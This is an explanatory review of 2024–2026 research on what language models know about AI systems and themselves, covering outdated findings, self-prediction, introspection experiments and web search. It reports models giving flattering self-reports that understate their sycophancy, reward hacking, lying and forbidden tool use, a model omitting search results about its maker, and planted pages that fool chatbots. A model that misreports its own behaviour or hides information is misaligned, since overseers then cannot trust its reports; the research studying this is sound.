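Models are fairly good at judging the strength of systems they have read about. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026) gave models the name of an AI system, some public facts about it and a few questions from a benchmark, and asked what share of the benchmark the system would answer correctly. Estimates from Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon put 77% to 80% of pairs of systems in the right order, compared with 64% for a rule that always ranks the newer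 system higher. In a further test, Claude did almost as well with only the system's name (81.7%) as with the full description (82.0%).

All the systems in the main comparison were released before the three models' training cutoffs. Systems released after the cutoffs are a better test of whether a model relies on old results, and the advantage is smaller for them.

| Model tested | Systems ranked | Advantage over ranking by release date |
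|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Released before its cutoff | 21 points |
| GPT-4.1 | Released after its cutoff | −4 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Released after its cutoff | 8 points |

Opus gained its eight points on pairs with one system from Anthropic or OpenAI and one from another company. When both systems came from those two companies, or neither did, Opus did no better than choosing by release date. The developer reputations Opus learned before the cutoff were therefore still useful, but they would mislead it if a lesser-known developer took the lead.

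The advantage may be smaller on newer systems because they are harder to rank from their names, not because the model's beliefs are outdated. Shan and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical formula that used only the release date, the developer and features of the name, such as the version number or the word "mini". Its performance dropped on newer systems by about as much as Opus's did. The study also told the models which systems to compare. When a user asks "Which model is best?", the model has to think of the candidates itself and can't include any released after its cutoff, so the user gets less help.

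Models also don't seem to store exact results. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) asked models to recall how often particular AI agents had succeeded on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. GPT-5.1 was off by an average of 18.9 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.1 by 13.4. When the prompt included descriptions and the results of other agents, the errors fell to 4.5 and 4.9 points. These errors were only slightly larger for agents whose results came out after the models' cutoffs, so a few recent results in the prompt can make up for much of what is missing from a model's training data.

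### Old findings about AI

Research on language models is another source of outdated beliefs, because much of it describes behaviour that newer models no longer show. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend across the models to estimate the effect expected by 30 September 2026, and called the finding expired if that estimate was a fifth of the original effect or less.

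| Verdict | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Models miscount letters and give up correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Models acting as judges prefer longer answers |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly findings about preferences and judgment |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Models acting as judges prefer their own output |

One expired finding is from 2023, when Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented citations when given the same prompts. An "expired" verdict describes the overall trend, so the effect can still be strong in a particular model.

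If a model had learned all 50 findings and applied them to the systems of September 2026, it would be largely wrong about 22 of them and would exaggerate another 17. But Queen and Zou tested how models behave and did not ask any model whether the findings still hold. A model's training data may also include reports that newer systems no longer make a particular mistake, or the model may treat a 2023 result as describing only the systems of that time. To find out whether models' beliefs are outdated, researchers would have to ask them whether current systems still show each effect and compare the answers with the retests.

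Two features of the literature make outdated beliefs more likely. The first is the delay between a model's release and the publication of studies about it. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 published comparisons of language models and found that in those published in 2026, the median age of the models was 531 days. Claude Fable 5.2's training data end in June 2026. A typical study published that month would describe a model from January 2025, which was 22 months old when Fable 5.2 came out.

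A second source of error is wording. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) points out that a sentence such as "Large language models achieve 68%" turns a result about one system into a present-tense claim about a changing group of systems. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) cites an April 2026 journal article that reported doctoral students outperforming "generative AI" on exam questions. The AI was GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The article acknowledges this limitation in its discussion section, but a summary that repeats only the headline result would omit it.

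A new release can overturn a ranking of AI models' capabilities, while a finding about how much students trust AI may hold for years. A model that discounted all older research equally would therefore undervalue the more durable findings.

### A 10% risk of catastrophe

Models also give consistent answers to a question about AI, though nobody can yet check whether those answers are right. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The wording came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, and the models had no system prompt or web access.

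| | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 models | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% |

The researchers' answers varied five times as much as the models'. Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which narrows the models' spread, but only by about a fifth according to Kauk's reliability figures. Models chose loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of answers.

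The models may be averaging what people have written. Their typical answer lies between the researchers' median and mean, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The survey and its results may well have been in the models' training data. Developers' choices in post-training could then have moved the answers closer together. If this is right, a user who consults several models will see an apparent consensus that doesn't exist among the people whose writing the models learned from.

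The other reading is that the estimates partly reflect some knowledge of what AI systems can do, including the models themselves. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model priced at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% for one priced at $16. Models released since March 2026 also agreed with each other more closely than earlier models did, which could be because they were responding to the same facts.

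The first reading has better support. After Kauk adjusted for price and other features, newer models did not give detectably higher estimates, although a new model is usually far more capable than an older one at the same price. If models based their estimates on their own abilities, the estimates should probably have risen over time. Newer models may give similar estimates because they share more training data, and expensive ones may have retained more of the literature on AI risk. The question is also about future AI, which a model could not assess from its own abilities alone, even if it had perfect information about them.

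Kauk proposes two ways to tell the readings apart. Researchers could check whether the estimates follow measured capabilities, or train a model without published estimates and see whether its estimate is still about 10%.

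## Do models know what they can do and how they behave?

When a user asks an assistant whether it would abandon a correct answer under pressure, it usually replies fluently. The reply may draw on knowledge of that particular model, or only on what the model has learned about AI assistants in general. The two are easy to confuse because a description of a typical assistant often fits an individual one. Kauk's 241 models may have agreed about AI risk because they had learned from the same literature, and models' descriptions of themselves may also come from the same texts.

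### Comparing predictions with behaviour

To separate these possibilities, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared how often models said they would behave in certain ways with how often they did, in *Strangers to Themselves*. Their nine evaluations covered accuracy on exam questions, demographic bias, sycophancy (here, giving way to a user who is wrong), reward hacking, lying under pressure, and several kinds of forbidden or harmful action by agents. They tested six small or mid-sized models and three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran each frontier model with and without reasoning and counted these as separate entries, for a total of 12.

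Each evaluation has several conditions, such as the subjects of an exam. The researchers measured a rate for each condition, obtained a prediction of it, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates, while 0 means they don't indicate which rates are higher. The table shows averages across models and evaluations.

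| Source of the prediction | Information supplied | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Description of the situation | +0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | The same measured rates | +0.28 |
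| The model, about itself | Exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Exact test items | +0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves (average) | Exact test items | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour (average) | None | +0.53 |

When a model saw only a description of the situation, its account of itself was almost useless. Seeing the exact items helped, but asking the model about itself (+0.24) had no detectable benefit over asking about "capable AI agents in general" (+0.28). The difference is within the margin of error.

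The +0.35 comes from averaging several models' answers, which removes some of the error in any single answer, so it doesn't show that another model describes the target's behaviour more accurately than the target does. A fairer comparison correlates each model's answers with its own behaviour (+0.27) and with the other models' behaviour (+0.25). If the answers were mainly about the model giving them, the first correlation should be clearly higher.

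Records of past behaviour gave a similar result. In a separate check on the smaller models, Blandfort and Pawar had each model read some of every model's measured rates and predict the rest. Models did no better with their own records (+0.24) than with those of others (+0.25).

### Giving way to a user who is wrong

The sycophancy evaluation of Llama 3.3 70B illustrates what these averages summarize. The researchers gave the model 20 exam questions in each subject. After each answer, the user insisted that a different option was correct. The sycophancy rate was the share of initially correct answers that the model then abandoned.

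The researchers also asked Llama how many times it would change its answer in 100 such situations. It predicted 0 for every subject. In their example, it also predicted 0 for a capable AI assistant in general.

Llama's predictions about itself never varied, so they could not show which subjects it gave way on most. Their correlation with its behaviour is undefined, and the averages count such cases as zero. When Llama saw the exact questions, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at +0.20. The average measured rate of the other models correlated with Llama's behaviour at +0.37, without using any answers from Llama. Llama tends to give way on the same subjects as other models, and this shared pattern predicted its behaviour better than its own answers did.

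### How much a model could have known

A correlation can also be low because the measured rates are too noisy to predict. If a model abandons 30% of its correct answers in a subject, a sample of 20 correct answers will often give a rate 10 percentage points too high or too low. Blandfort and Pawar calculated a *noise ceiling* for each model and evaluation, the correlation that a perfect predictor would reach despite this randomness. They dropped cases in which the measurements were too unreliable or the model's behaviour hardly varied. In the rest, a model that had seen the exact items typically reached only 27% of the ceiling, so noise does not explain most of the failure.

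Self-knowledge is also useful only where models differ. The same exam subjects are mostly hard for all of them, and only about 4% of the reliable variation in accuracy was specific to the individual model. In a test of whether a customer-service agent breaks an airline's rules, about 97% of the reliable variation was model-specific. Self-knowledge should have given a model a large advantage there, but its predictions correlated with its behaviour at only +0.11 when it was shown the exact test items. Even this result is not decisive, because the model saw only the start of a long conversation and had to guess the rest.

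Frontier models did not describe themselves detectably better than smaller ones. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, their advantage in direct self-report was +0.02, with an error range of −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement with scale remains possible. When the exact items improved frontier models' predictions about themselves, they also improved their predictions about other models.

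### A bias towards flattering answers

Models predicted more favorable rates when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact items. They also predicted higher exam accuracy for themselves.

More explicit questions could make the bias worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would reward hack 75% of the time on average, but predicted 0% when the question explained that this meant choosing a wrong answer for points. On a test of whether agents under pressure use a forbidden tool, models' direct self-reports were 42 points too low on average.

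A model may be hiding what it knows, or it may be answering a slightly different question. It could treat "Would you do this?" as a request for a commitment and naturally reply "I would not", whereas a question about AI agents in general is a request for a frequency. When Blandfort and Pawar compared answers about the same test items, 27% of the pairs had exactly zero for "you" and a higher figure for AI agents in general, while only 3% had the reverse.

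The test for concealment used a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. The model stated only how many behaviours on a list it would engage in, so it never had to admit to a particular one. These answers did not predict behaviour either, which counts against simple concealment but does not rule it out. Whatever the cause, a model's statement that it would not do something is weak evidence about what it will do.

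### Predicting success at a task

Models are somewhat better at judging whether they can complete a particular task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 Python programming tasks and asked them to estimate their probability of success before each attempt. Every model was overconfident, predicting a higher success rate than it achieved. But most were better than chance at giving higher probabilities to the tasks they could solve. Overconfidence fell steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, while the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

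In a second experiment, overconfidence cost the models money. The researchers offered each model nine work contracts, one at a time, and the model could decline any of them. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the tasks were chosen so that the model had a 50% chance of solving each one. Accepting a contract with success probability *p* earns an average of *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 dollars. A model that put its chances at 70% would therefore expect to earn 40 cents per contract, when the true average was zero. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high.

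Some models learned from their failures. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. By declining more contracts, it made better use of its ability to tell which tasks it could solve, though that ability had not improved. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates and made about zero profit.

In a third experiment, ten models had to update their predictions after every step of longer software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, even though they had more information. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that could reason before answering did no better than the others.

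### Why models both overrate and underrate themselves

The newest models Barkan and colleagues tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Blandfort and Pawar's results from summer 2026 include evidence that models can also underrate themselves. They asked how accurately a model would answer exam questions, first naming only the subject and then showing the questions.

| What the model saw | Prediction about itself | Prediction about AI agents in general |
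|---|---|---|
| Subject only | 8 points too low | 15 points too low |
| Exact questions | 7 points too high | 5 points too high |

Both errors can therefore occur in the same group of models. A question about overall ability may lead a model to rely on what it has read about AI, much of which describes older, weaker systems. Variengien's question about a capability index was also about overall ability. A specific exam question instead prompts the model to think of an answer, and a plausible answer may look correct even when it is wrong. Barkan and colleagues asked about specific tasks, so the overconfidence they found fits the second row of the table.

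This explanation is untested, but the last column supports part of it. Models underrated AI agents in general even more than they underrated themselves, so their low estimates probably come more from an outdated view of AI than from modesty.

Differences between model generations could also contribute. Suppose a model predicts that it will solve 80% of tasks but solves 60%. If its successor makes the same prediction and solves 90%, overconfidence has turned into underconfidence. However, generational differences cannot explain the difference between the two rows, because both rows describe the same models.

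### Recognising their own text

A model that could recognise its own writing would have another source of evidence about itself. Panickssery and colleagues in 2024, and Ackerman and Panickssery in 2025, reported that models could do this better than chance. Bai and colleagues disputed this in their 2025 test, arguing that the earlier improvements over chance were very small. They also pointed out that researchers had usually tested recognition in connection with self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own text when grading. A model could favour its own text because of its style, without recognising the author.

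Bai and colleagues had ten models each write 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. They asked every model whether it had written each text. Since each model had written a tenth of the texts, a model could score 90% by always answering "no". The models averaged 82.1% on the shorter texts and 72.3% on the longer ones, although longer texts should contain more clues.

The models did no better when they had to choose the author from a list. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, and random guessing would give 10%. GPT and Claude models had written 40% of the texts but received 94% of the guesses for short texts and 97.7% for long ones. Only four or five models named themselves at all, depending on text length. GPT-4.1 always named itself, but a model that does this can be right on a tenth of the texts without recognising any of them.

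The models seem to have guessed partly from reputation. In their reasoning, they often linked good writing to GPT and Claude, and in one case GPT-5 ruled itself out because "gpt-5 isn't released yet". An assistant makes the same mistake when it tells a user that a newer model does not exist, but GPT-5 made it about itself.

The failure was probably not due to a lack of clues. Blandfort and Pawar cite work in which classifiers identified the source of a text with high accuracy, and Parikh's method can identify a model from one-word answers. A model may contain the information needed to tell styles apart but still be unable to identify its own. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones could do better.

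### Evidence for introspection

Other experiments have found some self-knowledge that is hard to explain by general reading. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) defines *introspection* as a model's access to facts about itself that it could not derive from its training data alone. In practice, a model shows introspection if it correctly reports a fact about itself that a stronger model with the same training data would miss. The definition excludes a model's knowledge of its own name, which usually comes from post-training or the prompt.

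Researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict features of its own replies, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. They also trained GPT-4o to predict the same features of Llama's replies. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour more accurately than Llama predicted it, at 49.4% compared with 36.6%. More training data did not close the gap.

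In a further test, researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no self-prediction tasks. Afterwards, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it wasn't simply repeating remembered facts about how it used to answer.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts features of its own replies by *self-simulation*, in which it partly works out the reply it would give and identifies the required feature without writing the reply. This would explain why models failed to predict features of long outputs, such as the main character of a story. It would also explain why the result is compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's, since a model may be able to simulate one short reply but not its average behaviour over hundreds of situations. GPT-4o's predictions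 of whether Llama would change its answer when challenged were slightly better than Llama's own (76.5% against 74.5%).

Other work has found self-knowledge without asking models to describe themselves. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) used a test, inspired by research on animals, that let a model either answer a question or delegate it. A model with some sense of its confidence should delegate the questions it is likely to get wrong. Frontier models released since early 2024 showed increasing evidence of this ability, which fits the better-than-chance predictions in Barkan and colleagues' experiments.

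Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. To get a pattern for a concept such as "all caps", Lindsey compared the activations for a prompt in capitals with those for an ordinary prompt. Adding this pattern while Claude Opus 4.1 answered a question could make the model report an injected thought about loudness or shouting. It did so before writing anything that would have let it infer the concept.

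At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. In another test, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a reply where it did not belong. Opus 4.1 normally called it an accident, but accepted it as intentional if Lindsey had added the concept of bread to the model's earlier activations. Lindsey stresses that the models usually fail, and that they may invent the details they add to a correct report.

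### Passing the tests from cues in the input

These results are open to other explanations. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model may predict itself better than another model does simply because the two differ in training data or built-in tendencies. Its experiments compared models' judgments about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

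Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model must use information not available from the input, and its report must come from an internal representation *about* its own states. They showed that some earlier tests did not meet even the first condition.

In one such test, researchers sorted sentences into two groups by a model's activations and asked the model to learn the grouping from examples. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the input words, before the model had processed them together, and these did as well as the model or better. In a related version, they grouped the sentences in an arbitrary way unrelated to meaning, and the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the larger group. The model could therefore have passed the original test by noticing patterns in the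 sentences.

Lindsey's experiment meets the first condition, because the text stays the same when the activations change. Singh and colleagues asked whether the model detects the intervention or just notices that something is unusual. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but included an instruction such as "You are obsessed with X". Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often classified these prompts as injected thoughts. Even when "manipulation through the text" was one of the options, the models couldn't reliably distinguish it from an injected thought.

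This weakens the case for introspection in those models but leaves the question open for Claude, since outsiders cannot alter the activations of the models Lindsey used. Singh and colleagues also accept that researchers could probably train a model to tell the two interventions apart. Their deeper objection is that even this would not show introspection, because a program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold could detect interventions reliably without representing its own states.

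Evidence about how models produce their reports could help answer this objection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) kept the visible text fixed, varied where in the text the researchers intervened, and identified internal components that affected whether the model reported an intervention and where. The result of switching off one of these components counts against a direct link from the intervention to the answer. However, the researchers acknowledge that the process may begin by detecting an anomaly, so the study does not fully rule out the simpler account.

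### Training models to predict themselves

A model does not need introspection to give useful answers about itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) counts an answer as correct if it matches the model's behaviour, whatever the source of the knowledge. Its benchmark includes questions such as how likely a model is to answer correctly and whether a change to the prompt would change its answer. The paper compares each score with that of a simple rule based on the model's overall behaviour. If a model changes its answer in only 5% of cases, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time without any knowledge of particular cases.

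Strong models make simple mistakes when predicting their own behavior. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a school mathematics problem whose answer was 623. With a short misleading statement added to the problem, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini did so in all ten. But when shown both versions of the prompt, each model predicted that its answer would not change. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its program would use certain common functions, but only one of five programs did. It had considered the alternative method and judged it rare. Five samples give only a rough rate, but this result would be unlikely if the 92% estimate were right.

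Zeng and colleagues trained models to make these predictions. They generated questions from about 100 datasets, recorded how each model behaved, and rewarded it for predicting that behaviour. Average scores rose for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, including on datasets left out of training. But the trained models were not consistently better than other models at predicting their own behaviour. Qwen sometimes predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, although another pair of models did have an advantage in predicting themselves on one task. The models may have learned mostly how language models in general respond to prompts.

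There is some evidence that models learn about themselves more easily than about other models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which models needed significantly less data to learn to explain themselves than to explain another model. Models can also describe some trained habits without being trained on examples of such descriptions. In an experiment by Betley and colleagues, models that had learned to write insecure code could describe their code as insecure.

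Blandfort and Pawar found that what a model learns depends closely on the kind of question it is trained on. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 30,000 examples to predict features of its next reply, much as Binder and colleagues had done. Its accuracy on new examples of this kind rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its direct self-reports and its behaviour across situations barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. Three other models showed a similar pattern.

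Training on overall rates of behaviour worked better for predicting those rates, but it also changed how the models behaved. A model could therefore learn an accurate description of its earlier behaviour that no longer applied after training. The change in behaviour was small for Gemma 4 31B and much larger for Llama. A developer could repeat the measurements and training until the model's predictions matched its behaviour, though each round might change the behaviour again.

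An alternative is to give a model a record of its measured behaviour when it answers. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, such records raised the average correlation from +0.04 to +0.19. Claude Sonnet 4 made better use of the same records, so the benefit came from the information in them and did not require introspection.

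## What changes when a model can look itself up on the web?

Blandfort and Pawar improved models' descriptions of themselves by giving them records of measured behaviour. The web holds many similar records, including benchmark scores, release notes and users' complaints, so a model with a search tool could in principle find those about itself. Variengien gave recent models web access in December 2026 and found that their beliefs about themselves barely changed. A search can correct such a belief only if five steps succeed.

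| Step | What the model has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Decide to search | Notice that its stored answer may be out of date | It answers from memory |
| Find pages | Write queries that lead to current pages | It looks up only the systems it already knows |
| Judge the pages | Tell reliable pages from old, false or planted ones | It believes a hoax, or dismisses real news as fake |
| Match a page to itself | Work out which of the models described is the one running | It picks its predecessor |
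| Revise its belief | Let the page change its later answers and choices | It repeats the page but reasons as before |

A question about today's date or a rival system skips the matching step.

### Chatbots that do not search

In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied that the capture had not happened. Wired said such answers were expected because the model's training data ended in September 2024.

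The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disputed this explanation in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Two days after the capture, its researchers gave ChatGPT the same prompt, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers concluded that the problem was inconsistent decisions about when to search.

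Searching costs money and slows the reply, so chatbots don't search for every question. An automated system decides whether to search based on the prompt and its context, and companies don't disclose how it works. Perplexity, another chatbot with web search, also denied the capture. Its spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as likely fraud and so used less computing power to answer it.

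Two attempts at one question show that an old cutoff alone doesn't explain the error, but they are too few to show how often chatbots fail to search. Questions about AI models may be even less likely to trigger a search, because they can contain nothing unfamiliar. A question about Maduro's capture mentions an event that the model has no record of, whereas a model that assumes no time has passed since its cutoff can answer "What is the newest Claude model?" from memory.

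Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured how much search improves chatbots' accuracy on news questions. Over 14 days in February 2026, they used a language model to write 2,100 multiple-choice questions from each day's BBC News articles in six languages, and asked six chatbots to answer them. On the questions from the US and Canada service, switching search off lowered accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points. The chatbots still got 51% to 61% right, well above the 20% expected from guessing among five options, probably because many stories concerned people and conflicts already covered in the models' training data.

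### Finding a page about something similar

With search on, four of the six chatbots scored above 90%, led by Gemini 3 Flash at 95.6%. GPT-5 scored 85.0%, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69.0%. These scores somewhat overstate the chatbots' ability. In a one-day check, accuracy fell by about 16 points when the chatbots had to write an answer instead of choosing one. The questions also stated the date, so the chatbots did not have to detect that their knowledge was out of date.

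Most of the errors came from the search. In 39% of them, the chatbot found no adequate page, and in another 33% it found a page on the right subject that gave different details. For example, the BBC's Hindi service reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but a chatbot based its answer on English-language pages that gave the share as 10% to 12%.

A model looking for information about itself is especially prone to this kind of error, because the pages about its predecessor have almost the same titles and headings as its own and have been online longer. A page about Claude Opus 4.8 may seem to answer every question about Claude Opus 5 but give the older model's figures.

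### Searching from memory

Even a model that can search may mostly look for what it already believes. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan et al., 2026) studied this with BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard questions meant to require long browsing. Without any search tool, one model answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts. A high score on BrowseComp can therefore reflect memory as well as search skill.

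The researchers then let six models search a fixed collection of documents from which they had removed everything that supported the right answers, leaving only irrelevant and misleading documents. The average score fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2% with it, so the models got questions wrong that they could have answered correctly without searching.

A possible reason is that more than half of the models' queries contained key information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a page it had read. This share rose above 60% in later rounds of a search. When a search returned a document that supported the answer, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

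Fan and colleagues built a benchmark, LiveBrowseComp, to keep models from answering from memory. Each of its 335 questions depends on an obscure fact published in the preceding 90 days. No model scored above 2% without search. With search, 11 models scored between 28% and 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. People using only web search solved 30% of a set of BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions don't seem to be harder in themselves. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), which generates questions automatically from recent facts, reports a similar pattern. Accuracy was below 50% with web tools and below 11% without them.

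These scores are far lower than those on the BBC questions because the tasks are much harder. LiveBrowseComp excludes any question that a tester could solve within 30 minutes. Asking for the newest Claude model is closer to a BBC question, since the answer is a single, well-publicised fact.

A newly launched model searching for itself is in a worse position, like the one in the test with the missing documents, because few pages describe it correctly and many describe similar models. If it behaved as the models did in that test, a search could make it less accurate. Writing queries from memory would make this worse, because a model that believes GPT-5 is OpenAI's latest will search for comparisons with GPT-5 and find many. Nobody has tested this directly, and all the models in the study date from May 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may search better.

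### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model the date. The model, whose pretraining data ended in 2024, rejected it. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, he showed it news articles, images and search results as proof. Gemini accused him of trying to trick it with AI-generated fakes and pointed out supposed giveaways in the images.

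Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to switch on the model's search tool. Once he did, Gemini looked up the headlines, accepted the date and apologised. It wrote, "My internal clock was wrong." Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) gives the same account, but both articles rely on Karpathy's posts, so they count as one piece of evidence.

A single conversation shows that a leading model can reject true evidence about the date and accept the same facts after a search, but it doesn't show how often this happens or what changed the model's answer. Gemini may have changed its answer because the search gave it more evidence than the screenshots had, or because the evidence came from a tool instead of the user.

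Other reports make it less likely that Karpathy's conversation was a fluke. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user reported that the previous version gave the correct date in Google's web app but insisted it was 2024 in AI Studio, Google's developer service. A reply pointed out that the app gives the model tools for finding the date. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post from the week of the release, reports that Gemini 3 often assumed its surroundings were fabricated.

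Search did not always bring a model's view of the present fully up to date. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes tests of Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026 with search switched on. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model answered correctly, but its visible reasoning treated news from 2026 as a sign of satire or an alternate reality. When asked which language models were at the frontier, it described GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 in its reasoning as speculative, although both were already in use. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable. In the behavioural sense of belief, Gemini had only partly revised its view, since it repeated what it found while reasoning as if the year were still 2024.

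The training data are one plausible cause. In text written before 2025, almost any passage set in late 2025 is a forecast or fiction, so a model may learn to treat such a date as a sign that the passage is invented.

In the BBC study, 8% of errors across all six chatbots occurred because the model overrode what it had found with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs. For Gemini 3 Pro the figure was 21%, but it made few errors, so this happened in only about 1.3% of its answers.

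### When disbelief is reasonable

Some web pages should not be believed. In early 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain wrote an article on his personal website ranking technology journalists by hot dog eating skill. He put himself first and cited a championship he had invented. He told Scientific American, in the interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claims within 24 hours. The article took him 20 minutes to write, and only Claude was not fooled by it, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

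The hoax probably worked because no other page covered the subject. Many claims about a new AI system also appear on only one page, especially before its launch. Somebody could plant a page announcing a Claude model that doesn't exist, or a page attributing an invented fault to a real model. A model that treated every page it found as accurate would then be wrong about itself or other models.

Gemini was therefore not foolish to suspect Karpathy's screenshots. The larger problem was its confidence about the year, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model gives a 1% chance that the year is 2025. A user then shows it news from 2025, which is 20 times as likely to happen in 2025 as in 2024, when the news would have to be fake. The odds that the year is 2025 rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%, so the model still concludes that the news is probably fake.

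| Evidence for 2025 | How much it multiplies the odds | Result from a 1% start | Result from a 50% start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots from the user | 20 | 17% | 95% |
| Pages from the model's own search | 1,000 | 91% | 99.9% |

A model that accounted for the months between its training cutoff and its use would start much closer to 50%, and the same screenshots would convince it. More screenshots would add little, because a user who can fake one can fake others too. A search the model runs itself is harder for a user to tamper with, so its results can correct even a very poor starting estimate.

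Developers can easily fake search results. In one evaluation, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 false results reporting that the company had disbanded its interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, amid a scandal. In some cases the model left this out of its answer to the user. A model's answer may therefore omit what it has read about its maker. The test also shows that a model that suspects its search results are fake will sometimes be right.

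Suspicion also protects a model against mistakes in the user's question. Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in each of a set of news questions, for instance by attributing a figure to the wrong organisation. Four chatbots scored 88% to 96% on the ordinary questions but 19% to 70% on the altered ones. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 20%, the lowest rate of the four.

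So Gemini 3 Pro was both the quickest to override its sources and the best at noticing false premises. With only four models, this could be chance, but it suggests that making a model more likely to accept new evidence could also make it easier to fool. A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wondered whether Gemini's disbelief was a side effect of training it to resist *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read.

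### What recent models learned about themselves

Variengien labels his findings "Quick experimental results", and they are best treated as preliminary. He used OpenRouter, with no system prompt, to ask the latest Claude and OpenAI models which AI model they thought they were. The models could give several guesses, each with a probability, and the probabilities did not have to add up to one.

The models could identify their family but not their tier or version. Users of the chat apps would rarely notice this, because the system prompt there includes the model's full name.

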